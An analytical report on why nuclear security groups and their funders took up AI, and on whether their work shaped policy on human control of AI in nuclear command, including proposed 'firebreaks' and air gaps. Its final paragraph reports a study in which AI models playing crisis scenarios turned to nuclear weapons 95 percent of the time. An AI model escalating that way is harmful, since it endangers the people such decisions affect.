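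The *Bulletin* has also taken money for AI work from the Future of Life Institute, whose *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) announced a grant of $315,975 in July 2025 for articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and military systems. The grant led to a year-long series, which the *Bulletin*'s *The AI Power Trip* (2025) introduced that October. Nuclear weapons are at most a small part of the series' subject. The newsletter that launched it led with an article on how a new US visa fee would affect AI research.

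This is an earmarked project (step 2), and it is smaller than the $825,000 that Carnegie Corporation approved for the *Bulletin* two months after the Future of Life Institute's grant. The magazine still covers AI and nuclear weapons outside the series. Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could worsen the mistakes people make in a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue, however, opens with the Trump administration's effect on climate science.

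### Has ICAN made the same move?

ICAN, which IPPNW helped found in 2007, has warned about AI for years without changing what it asks for. *Worrying About Artificial Intelligence Starting a Nuclear War* (Vanian, 2019) reported that ICAN's then director, Beatrice Fihn, was already worried that hackers could break into AI used in nuclear programmes or use deepfakes to trick a country into attacking. Her successor, Melissa Parke, published an article on AI in nuclear weapons in November 2023. Together with the 2025 webinar, these warnings are enough to put ICAN at step 1, slightly higher than its spending report alone would.

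Parke also went to Castel Gandolfo. In an interview on the website of the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, she said that AI in military systems was increasing an already very high nuclear risk, and she described both disarmament and the governance of AI as moral questions comparable to the abolition of slavery. When the interviewer asked what world leaders could do in the next year to make the world safer, her only practical suggestion was to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

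## Why did the organizations turn to AI?

There are four main explanations. Militaries began putting AI into nuclear systems, which changed the danger. Nuclear groups were short of money, and donors interested in AI had money to give. Governments that would not negotiate over warheads were still willing to talk about AI. And AI attracts journalists, students and legislators, whom nuclear groups often struggle to reach. The danger is probably the main reason the subject came up, while money best explains when particular projects started and stopped. The political explanation fits fewer projects, mostly ones involving China, and there is little evidence that groups turned to AI to get attention.

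### Did the danger change?

The organizations usually cite danger as their reason. NTI's *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security* argues that AI improves so quickly that a private company's decision could create a new danger almost immediately. NTI interviewed 30 experts to find out which dangers mattered. The European Leadership Network wrote in July 2026 that AI was already changing how a nuclear crisis could unfold. But a group that wanted money or publicity would also cite danger, so it helps to look at what militaries are doing.

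Funders cite the testimony that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, gave to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), he said the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also wanted AI to help protect command networks from intruders. He promised that people would keep authority over AI, with a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the analysis a president sees as well as the launch order.

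This is fairly weak evidence that the danger had already changed. Cotton was describing future use and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in nuclear systems. The passage takes up less than one page of a statement more than 25 pages long. Cotton also listed five evolving threats, which did not include AI: cyberattacks, attacks on satellites, new kinds of missile, interference with the electromagnetic spectrum and disruption of supply chains. Yet in October 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* cited the testimony as evidence that the military was already integrating AI into nuclear systems. That claim was better supported by March 2026, when the head of the command called AI "integral" to its mission.

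Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, Carnegie Corporation grantees who direct Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, told the foundation there was little evidence that new technology had significantly changed any nuclear-armed state's strategy in the past decade. They see mostly newer versions of old weapons and a lot of overpromising by companies and militaries. Daniel Kroth, of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, partly answered them by arguing that leaders react to what they believe a technology can do, so it could make a crisis worse before it works as advertised. That may be true, but it makes it hard to disprove that the organizations turned to AI because of its dangers, since almost any fear of AI would count as evidence.

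### Money

Nuclear security organizations had a financial motive to turn to AI. Private funding had fallen steeply by 2021, and MacArthur's exit took away core support. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, attributes the departure of MacArthur and Hewlett to a lack of measurable progress toward their policy goals, which suggests that the remaining groups needed a new argument for funding as well as new donors. Persbo and Seyle, who work for the consortium member PAX sapiens, blamed the "funding crisis" partly on a shortage of new ideas and new people. In a 2025 email, the Arms Control Association stressed the need for new sources of support and welcomed the consortium. If money drove the turn to AI, the groups that lost the most funding should have changed the most, and AI projects should start when grants start and stop when they end.

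The field's main funder, Carnegie Corporation of New York, sought donors with other interests. When the consortium launched in April 2025, Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, hoped to attract funders concerned with existential threats and emerging technologies, as well as traditional supporters of peace work. So if AI donors gain influence over nuclear work, Carnegie's search for new donors will be part of the reason.

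Grant rules can also push groups toward new subjects. In its January 2025 call, Carnegie Corporation of New York allowed applicants to build on existing work only if they expanded or developed it, and preferred organizations it was not already funding. The consortium's second call requires "a meaningful advance in scope, reach, or approach", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). A team that wants to keep counting warheads has to present its work as something new, and adding AI is an easy way to do that. How often applicants do this is unknown.

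Foundations have reshaped security research before. In *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States*, Evangelista (2025) describes how the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million in 1973 for university work on arms control. Harvard used its $3 million share to set up what is now the Belfer Center. After the Cold War, Ford turned to domestic issues, while the MacArthur Foundation broadened its security programme to include migration and sustainability. MacArthur later ended its institutional support for Cornell's peace programme.

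Evangelista also gives an example of grantees adapting a donor's plan to their own needs. In 2002 MacArthur offered to fund new faculty posts for scientists who worked on security, if the universities would keep the posts afterwards. Cornell created a post, but many universities used the money for posts they already had. Evangelista, who teaches at Cornell, calls the account idiosyncratic, but it suggests that a new grant title does not always mean new work.

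### A political opening

In November 2026 Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, explained that it had started a project on AI and nuclear risk because governments might cooperate on AI. It pointed first to the failures of arms control. New START expired without a successor, partly because of the war in Ukraine and partly because American officials worried that their arsenal was too small to deal with China's build-up. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Meanwhile, nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence. The United States, for example, is pursuing the Golden Dome missile defence system, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal.

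Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt the Cold War model of arms control, which two superpowers built, to three nuclear peers. It thinks the disputes that could lead to war, such as those over Ukraine or Taiwan, are probably too hard to settle now. Domestic politics could also prevent a treaty or stop governments from carrying one out. But concern about AI has created momentum for international cooperation, which has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside traditional arms control. The centre wants nuclear risk reduction to "piggyback" on this momentum. It suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other uses of AI or other nuclear questions.

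Perry World House considers several objections: AI changes quickly, governments like to keep their options open while a technology is young, and private companies do much of the development. It replies to the first that what matters is how fast militaries can absorb AI into their training and routines, which takes years. It also points out that companies' standards and testing methods are partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to secret weapons programmes. It has less of an answer to governments' wish to keep their options open, and it accepts that rivals would have to find common interests and trust each other to keep an agreement. Much depends on China, so the project will look for measures that Beijing might accept.

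China's behaviour gives the argument some support. In January 2022 its top arms control official, Fu Cong, proposed that the five recognized nuclear powers discuss "even AI", along with outer space and missile defence (The Japan Times, 2022). Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* notes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was the first to give emerging fields such as AI their own chapter. Yet China will not discuss the growth of its arsenal, according to the May 2026 Chatham House comment *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal*.

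AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that September, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The same month, US and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. They warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

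However, talking about AI commits a government to little. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries adopted a non-binding promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed a similar principle that November. Governments might even prefer to discuss AI because they can do so without giving up any warheads. In that case, the talks could become a substitute for arms control.

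### Attention and new people

In Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Mallory Stewart of the Council on Strategic Risks said of AI that "everyone is excited about it or terrified of it". That interest helps a field that struggles to attract outsiders' attention. When Axios reported on the consortium, it singled out space and AI from a wider effort. In its 2025 technology call, Carnegie Corporation strongly encouraged early- and mid-career researchers to lead projects, so it may have seen the subject partly as a way to recruit.

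The evidence that this works is weaker. Senator Edward Markey took part in the AI roundtable held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), but he has campaigned on nuclear weapons since the 1980s, so AI did not bring him to the issue. The thousands of applications for FAS's AI safety fellowships are weak evidence that the applicants would work on nuclear policy. NTI reached the public without relying on AI, by advising the makers of *A House of Dynamite*.

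### Timing, winners and losers

The order of events makes it hard to argue that AI donors moved into the field after MacArthur left and changed its direction:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Carnegie Corporation invites research on AI and other technologies that affect nuclear risk |
| 2018–2021 | Saalman, SIPRI and NTI publish on AI and nuclear weapons |
| January 2023 | Deadline for a Carnegie Corporation call on US nuclear politics |
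| September 2024 | The Future of Life Institute funds FAS's AI project |
| January 22, 2025 | Carnegie Corporation invites proposals on emerging technologies |
| Early 2025 | NTI launches FutureSafe |
| February 13, 2025 | The Center for a New American Security publishes a report on AI and nuclear weapons |
| March 26, 2025 | Cotton testifies to the Senate |
| October 2025 | Carnegie Corporation announces its technology grants |

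Carnegie Corporation of New York said in its 2016 call that it had started a research initiative on technology and nuclear risk two years earlier. By early 2023 it was asking about the politics of nuclear weapons in the United States instead, so its interest in technology was old but not constant. Cotton's testimony cannot have prompted the foundation's 2025 call, which came two months earlier, though officials had discussed military AI long before then. The foundation awarded $3.2 million, more than the $2.5 million it had planned, perhaps because it found more good proposals than it expected or became more worried.

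The Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank, published its report three weeks after the call. CNAS (2025) recommended clearer criteria for when humans must stay in the loop and crisis measures with China and Russia. Such research usually takes months, so the call is unlikely to have prompted it. NTI's programme started before Carnegie Corporation made its awards, so the awards are unlikely to have prompted that work either. Funding explains the FAS project much better, since the project began with a grant and ended at about the time the grant did.

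The size of an organization's financial loss does not reliably predict whether it turned to AI. MacArthur's exit hurt the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation badly, but the Center won no AI grant from Carnegie Corporation, while the much richer NTI started a standing AI programme. This comparison is evidence only against the simple claim that desperate organizations took whatever funding was available. Money may still have mattered, because the groups most in need of grants may also have had the fewest staff to write proposals or learn about AI.

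Money and warnings also do not explain why IPPNW took up AI more fully than ICAN, since neither organization has a known AI grant and both have heard the same warnings. The desire for publicity does not explain much of the difference either, because ICAN is a public campaign and had at least as much reason to want it. Individual leaders' interests may have mattered more than the four explanations allow.

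The organizations cut too little of their work for the cuts to show much about why they turned to AI. NTI still campaigns against nuclear testing and the consortium still funds arms control research, work they would probably have cut if they had turned to AI because they considered treaties hopeless. FAS still counts warheads, technical work that would have been an obvious thing to cut if the organizations had mainly wanted publicity. However, if a lack of money kept people from proposing some projects, there would be no record of them.

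Danger and money are the hardest explanations to separate. Carnegie Corporation says it funded this research because it feared that AI would complicate nuclear systems in unpredictable ways. If so, a group that turned to AI because Carnegie was funding it was also responding indirectly to the danger. Politics and money are just as hard to separate at Perry World House, which already had a consortium grant for work on US–China confidence-building.

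### What donors can do to nuclear research

The most detailed study of donors' influence, *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022), examined think tanks with a different kind of donor: companies that make nuclear weapons systems or governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. The researchers started with the top 40 foreign policy institutions and the top 40 defence institutions in a 2017 ranking. They had 45 left after removing duplicates, seven institutions with too little information about their donors, and one with a narrow focus on corruption. They then checked published donor lists and interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and the researchers did not claim they were.

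About 91 percent of the think tanks had received money from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, 58 percent from nuclear weapons companies, and 56 percent from both. Egeland and Pelopidas write that all 45 had at least one of these sources, but their percentages work out to only about 42 think tanks. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument. A bigger limitation is that many think tanks did not disclose how much they received or which programme the money supported.

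The interviews suggested that outright censorship was rare, though one researcher said that a think tank had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. Egeland and Pelopidas thought funders' most important influence was in choosing which questions and people to fund. One analyst believed think tanks would work on disarmament if it paid well, because they "go where the money is".

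Egeland and Pelopidas accept in a shorter article, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, that experts with such funding can do good work and that close contact with governments may sometimes help. Their longer study did not compare what think tanks wrote with and without this money, which would have been difficult because almost every institution in the sample took some. Analysts who already support nuclear deterrence may also be more likely to attract such donors, so similar views do not prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Researchers who had traced weapons companies' gifts to 12 think tanks likewise wrote in *Responsible Statecraft* (2021) that their work did not prove influence.

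Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) welcomed the findings. In it, Brett Heinz, who had studied another think tank's ties to the arms industry, argued that an institution hardly needs censorship if it only hires people who agree with its funders. The reception was not entirely independent. The article's author had already co-written a paper on think tank funding for the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, and Pelopidas later spoke on a panel at the institute, recorded in its *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025).

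The finding about who gets funded probably applies best to donors interested in AI. A foundation that asks for proposals on AI will get them, even if it never interferes with the results. There is much less reason to expect censorship, because Carnegie Corporation invited proposals in 2016 arguing that the threat from new technologies was "inflated or misguided", and in 2025 it funded Mian and Glaser's programme and published their doubts. Donors' influence on the field as a whole should be modest while AI alone receives about 6 percent of the new grant money, but it could be strong inside a project with a single donor, such as the one at FAS.

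The donors' interests are different too. A missile manufacturer profits when governments buy missiles, but the Future of Life Institute makes no money when people worry about AI. It is more like a foundation that wants to abolish nuclear weapons, a kind of donor that Egeland and Pelopidas left for later research. Pelopidas' own research programme refuses money from antinuclear activists as well as from the nuclear weapons industry, because commitment to a cause can also create a conflict of interest. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also refuses money from companies that make nuclear weapons, and from governments, according to the study, but it accepted the Future of Life Institute's grant for articles on AI. A company that sells AI to the military would more closely resemble the donors in the study, and no such company paid for the AI projects at FAS, IST, the Arms Control Association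 or the *Bulletin*.

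## What has the AI–nuclear work achieved in policy?

The work has produced many reports, meetings and proposals, but there is little evidence that it has changed what governments do. Three government actions since 2024 look like successes: a shared US–Chinese position on human control of nuclear weapons, a passage in US law, and a UN General Assembly resolution. Outside experts plausibly helped with the US–Chinese position, but through a dialogue that nuclear organizations neither ran nor funded.

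Reports and events are outputs, and they are easy to count. In summer 2026 the Arms Control Association sent its director and two board members to the Vatican meeting, announced a briefing in Washington, and asked donors to support more work on AI, according to its *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Outcomes are things governments do, such as changing a rule or making a promise, and they are the organizations' achievements only if the organizations helped bring them about.

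Nobody has measured whether this work has made nuclear war less likely. Part of the difficulty is that no model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made this point in 2025 in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, where he wrote that exercises and war games are therefore crucial but insufficient. It may also be unclear whether an effect is good or bad overall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* includes possible effects of both kinds, from more time for leaders to a new arms race.

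### The Firebreaks project

Firebreaks is a useful test of the work because it aims to produce specific rules. The Arms Control Association and the European Leadership Network run it with the $500,000 grant from Carnegie Corporation. When Carnegie announced the grant in October 2025, the third partner was the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, an AI safety group. The project's page, the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, now lists the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab instead, with no explanation for the change. The Berkeley lab already had nuclear funding from Carnegie, so the project has moved closer to the established nuclear field.

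The partners think that a decade of research has shown how AI could make a crisis worse, but has produced only "tentative and scattershot" recommendations. They plan to start by asking specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations to list possible policies. They will then test these for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, in which players talk through an imagined crisis. Finally, experts on other nuclear-armed countries will consider whether the same policies could work there. The European Leadership Network will help mainly with that last stage.

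There is no sign yet that a government has adopted any of the proposals, but the two-year project is only about halfway through, so this is a weak criticism of it.

### What would a firebreak do?

Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, described the idea in a speech at the Vatican meeting. In the association's published text, he asks nuclear-armed states to build automatic "tripwires" or "firebreaks" into their command systems. These would block any action that leads to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it. He also wants AI programs that help with early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority.

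If an AI program combining radar and satellite data wrongly reported incoming missiles, other military software that could act on the report directly might raise the alert level or assign targets before anyone had checked the data. A firebreak would hold those actions until an authorized person approved them. Physical separation would go further, because a program with no connection to the launch system cannot send it anything, even if it malfunctions or is hacked.

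Neither measure would correct the false warning. If the person in charge trusted the program and approved the action, the firebreak would have worked as designed and the action would still go ahead. An automatic block also has to let a genuine order through, so militaries would want strong evidence that it could not stop one by mistake.

Kimball's proposal on targeting would require militaries to give up more. In his September 2026 editorial for the Arms Control Association, he proposes that AI software not be used to choose targets for nuclear war plans or for "adaptive" targeting, which means picking new targets after a nuclear war has begun. He worries that commanders under pressure will receive a menu of options from an algorithm and overlook solutions a person might have thought of.

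Pranay Vaddi, the senior arms control official on President Biden's National Security Council, sees some advantages in what Kimball wants to ban. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, he suggested that AI could tell a president which targets other weapons had already destroyed, when human staff could not keep track. He also thought better tracking might let conventional weapons deal with some targets, such as mobile missile launchers. The United States might then need fewer nuclear weapons. Few officers want a computer to decide on a launch, but some will want its help with targeting, so a ban on that help will be much harder to win.

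The other proposals concern oversight. Kimball wants independent audits and a requirement that military officials report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of government experts. Secrecy is the main obstacle. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military a "well-kept secret", and the software closest to nuclear command is presumably among the hardest for outsiders to inspect.

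### Making human control testable

A promise to keep a human in the loop is difficult to test, because an officer who approves everything the computer recommends is still in the loop. A rule that warning software must have no link to the launch system is easier to test, because an engineer can look for the link, even if only engineers from the same government are allowed to look. In November 2026 the magazine of the Arms Control Association published an article arguing that agreements between countries must turn the broad principle of keeping a human in the loop into working safeguards.

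Shanahan (2026) made a related distinction at the association's September briefing in Washington. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the NC3 equipment that supports it. Advanced AI can affect both, in different ways. A test of the equipment might show that a warning program is accurate, but not whether the people using it can still tell when it is wrong. Finding that out would require exercises with real officers and deliberately false data.

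Countries would also have to agree on what they were testing. SIPRI notes that each country has its own understanding of "human control". Kimball complains that there are no agreed definitions and that nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how they put human control into practice.

### The US–China statement

According to the official accounts, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024. It was the first time the two countries had taken this position together.

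The idea had circulated in the US government for at least three years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official panel led by Eric Schmidt, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, said on the same podcast as Vaddi that he suggested a public promise in mid-2021. Pentagon officials found the idea strange. McGuire thinks the promise got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because those officials had more important concerns. Britain and France made similar promises that year, and US officials then spent about two years seeking one from China.

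By this account, the nuclear organizations played a small role at most. Vaddi says that think tanks and academics had been discussing AI for a few years by 2022, and SIPRI and NTI had both published on it. Hruby, who co-wrote NTI's paper, had also joined the government. But neither McGuire nor Vaddi credits a nuclear organization with the pledge. NTI's FutureSafe, Firebreaks and IST's training course all began after the Lima meeting, so they cannot have contributed to the pledge.

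The analysts Scharre and Depp had argued for such a step in an article earlier in 2024, and in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) they call the leaders' statement a "valuable first step." Their proposal was in line with policy, but the White House was already pursuing the same goal.

#### A dialogue that got there first

An unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing has the strongest claim to a policy achievement. Experts from both countries had met since October 2019 to discuss AI and national security. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported in April 2024 that the two teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese presidents took the same position seven months later.

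Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, linked the dialogue to the presidents' endorsement of the principle. He said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the participants were proud of the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and credited the endorsement to a glossary of AI terms that the two teams had published that August.

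The order of events fits the claim, but the dialogue cannot have persuaded Washington to adopt a policy that the US had already announced in 2022. It more likely influenced Beijing, since a former Chinese vice foreign minister was involved from the start and the Chinese team probably had a way to reach officials. That influence is unconfirmed without an account from the Chinese government of why it agreed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought the dialogue had built understanding among the experts, but she admitted that political tension had limited its progress.

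The presidents may not have needed much persuading. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that each government already thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Vaddi would not call it an agreement either, though he considers it a win to get the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting. If they are right, the dialogue may have helped the governments express a position they already held, which is useful but much less than changing a policy.

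Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute funded the dialogue, which began before the recent turn to AI. So the nuclear field's funders had little to do with the best example of outside influence on AI and nuclear weapons.

#### Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI several times in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments would hold talks on it. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

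Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work. That same week Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements that covered nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

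The nuclear organizations had asked for something more specific. Before the September meeting, Kimball called for talks on reducing nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapon systems. Shanahan hoped the two leaders would begin turning the 2024 principle into concrete measures. A channel for AI incidents could help if an AI system interfered with nuclear command, but it might also cover many other kinds of incident.

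Concern about powerful AI models also explains the renewed talks better than lobbying by nuclear experts does. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the talks to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown flaws in software. After the May meeting, Bessent described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a separate issue from nuclear command.

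### The UN resolution

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on AI in NC3 on November 6, 2025. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to fundsforNGOs, a website for charities. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led the effort. Most nuclear-armed states and many of their allies opposed it or abstained, while most countries without nuclear weapons supported it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1.

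The text urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep any command system using AI under human control, and to explain how they carry them out. It also warns that AI could shorten decision times and mislead leaders even when a human formally decides. Some governments thought such rules were premature because AI might improve early warning. Others objected that nobody had defined terms such as "meaningful human control", or preferred to discuss the subject elsewhere. Some may also have been reluctant to promise complete human control after decades of partial automation.

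The resolution is not binding, and its effect so far is hard to see. In 2026 Russia reported to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that people play a decisive role in its nuclear decisions. The United States reported that it would keep a human in the loop, both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out. These reports look a little like what the General Assembly asked for, but both countries might well have written the same thing without the resolution. The US promise dates from 2022, and Russia described its approach as "an immutable constant".

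Experts' years of writing on the subject may have helped make the resolution possible, but there is no evidence that any particular organization drafted it or won votes for it. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) lists a briefing that the association took part in at the First Committee a month before the vote, but the briefing was about the end of New START. The clearest influence ran in the other direction, since Kimball used the resolution as the basis for his proposal for regular reporting.

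In 2023 the State Department drafted a political declaration on military AI that promised human control over every action critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version omits that promise. Kimball also reports that the series of military AI summits held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña lacks support from the United States, Russia and China.

### US law

In 2024 Congress made it US policy that carrying out a president's decision must require "positive human actions", even with AI in the system. The passage is in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Vaddi explains that Congress also encouraged the Pentagon to use AI for decision support, such as combining data from sensors and intelligence, and told it to ensure that AI adds no new risks.

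The phrase "positive human actions" may go further than the US–China statement. Vaddi thinks it could mean that a commander who receives authority from the president must also act personally before a weapon is used. This requirement matters little while the president decides and crews carry out the order, but it would matter more if the United States had many short-range nuclear weapons for regional war and commanders chose when to fire them.

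The law states a principle and leaves the Pentagon to work out what that principle requires. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2026 that the Pentagon's position on keeping a human in the loop had not changed. Kimball still considers the law inadequate and wants new national legislation. In September 2026, he wrote that lawmakers were failing to keep up with the technology.

There is no evidence that the nuclear organizations got the passage included in the law. Firebreaks started the following year, and its partners treat the law as their starting point.

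### Does a promise about launch matter?

Governments may have accepted human control because it requires almost nothing of them. In 2023 a former US official told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine, now or later. If so, promising not to do it would not change their behavior.

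That is mostly right, but the promise has some value. McGuire points out that China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy, so even a short shared statement gives diplomats something to work from. But Russia was not part of the Lima statement, so the statement did nothing about the system that most resembles the danger. That Russian system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, is partly automated and designed to retaliate if an attack kills the country's leaders. McGuire thinks Russia is the only country with such a system, and that it has one because it does not fully trust its own people to carry out an order.

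Technology could also make the promise less clear. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a general plan of attack, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets. The president would have decided to use nuclear weapons, but nobody would have approved the individual strikes. The United States has no such nuclear weapons, and Vaddi is looking about 30 years ahead.

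The harder question is how AI shapes what a leader believes before deciding. Agahi describes how it could change the way that warning information is processed, checked and presented. Shanahan thinks this may be the most serious risk, because AI could speed up decisions and influence what commanders believe to be true without ever having authority over a weapon. The existing promises cover this much less well than they cover the launch decision itself:

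| Promise or text | The decision to launch | The information behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered: human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing" the decision |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence law, 2024 | Covered, including carrying out the order | Encourages AI here, but without added risk |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Asks for human oversight of any command system that uses AI |
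| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Covered if it applies to nuclear weapons | Unclear |

A complete ban on AI in NC3 would close the gap, but McGuire calls the idea "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. Governments would instead have to agree on how much a leader may rely on a program, what tests it must pass, and what other evidence the leader must see. None of the texts in the table settles those questions.

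Rules that cover only nuclear systems might also miss much of the problem. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with nuclear operations a lower priority. The Pentagon has already used AI to help analyze intelligence and plan operations in Iran. A president in a nuclear crisis would rely on some of the same intelligence, so AI could affect the decision without being part of NC3.

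## Has nuclear security become a branch of AI risk reduction?

Nuclear security overlaps with AI risk reduction, the work of preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, but has not become a branch of it. One project at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) came close to being one. Most of the field still treats nuclear war as a danger whether or not AI is involved. AI specialists have borrowed more ideas from the nuclear field than they have supplied, although AI is by far the larger and richer field.

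A branch depends on the larger subject it belongs to. Cardiology gets its training and its purpose from medicine and would make no sense without it. If nuclear security were a branch of AI risk reduction in this way, little nuclear work would survive a loss of interest in AI. Five tests can show how near the field is to that position:

| Test | What a branch would look like |
|---|---|
| Money | Donors concerned with AI risk pay for most nuclear work |
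| Questions | AI organizations decide what nuclear experts study |
| Careers | People train in AI risk and then specialize in nuclear weapons |
| Concepts | Nuclear experts explain their subject with ideas from AI safety |
| Purpose | Nuclear war matters mainly as one way AI could do harm |

Whether nuclear security has become a branch of AI risk reduction depends mostly on the purpose of the organizations' work. An organization could take money from AI donors and hire AI specialists while still working to prevent nuclear war for its own sake.

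### Who pays, and who asks the questions?

The subjects of the new nuclear grants give little support to the claim that nuclear security has become a branch of AI risk reduction, since about 6 percent of the money goes to AI alone. The donors' interests support it somewhat more, since Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, both founding members of the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, also fund AI safety. But in its January 2026 announcement, published by Carnegie Corporation of New York, the consortium describes its projects as work on "immediate and long-term nuclear dangers". Longview also keeps a separate fund for nuclear weapons, for which it welcomes proposals on NATO-Russia relations, how to end a nuclear war, and the effects of one.

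Judged by its funding, nuclear security is not a branch of AI risk reduction. It depends partly on donors who could come to see it as one, but a donor who decided that AI was more urgent could move the money to AI safety without first turning nuclear experts into AI experts.

The Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on AI, has influenced the questions nuclear security organizations ask more than their funding. In November 2023 it published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a set of US policy recommendations by Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein. Ten months later it gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) the grant for a project on AI and global risk. In the project's final report, FAS thanks Chaudhry for his partnership throughout, though it says the views are not necessarily the institute's. The first chapter is about what kind of technology AI is, which is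 a sensible start for a report on AI but an unlikely one for a nuclear team.

Other funders have been less directive. In 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York asked for research on AI and other new technologies, but it chose researchers who disagreed about how much these technologies mattered. James McKeon, a programme officer there, called the disagreement "a good thing". Most of the headings in the consortium's calls for proposals were on nuclear topics.

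A June 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers argues that grants have nonetheless encouraged researchers to ask the wrong question. Its main example is a King's College London study in which AI models played out international crises and turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. The result made headlines, but the commentary calls the scenario unrealistic. It reports that scores of similar projects have received millions of dollars in funding.

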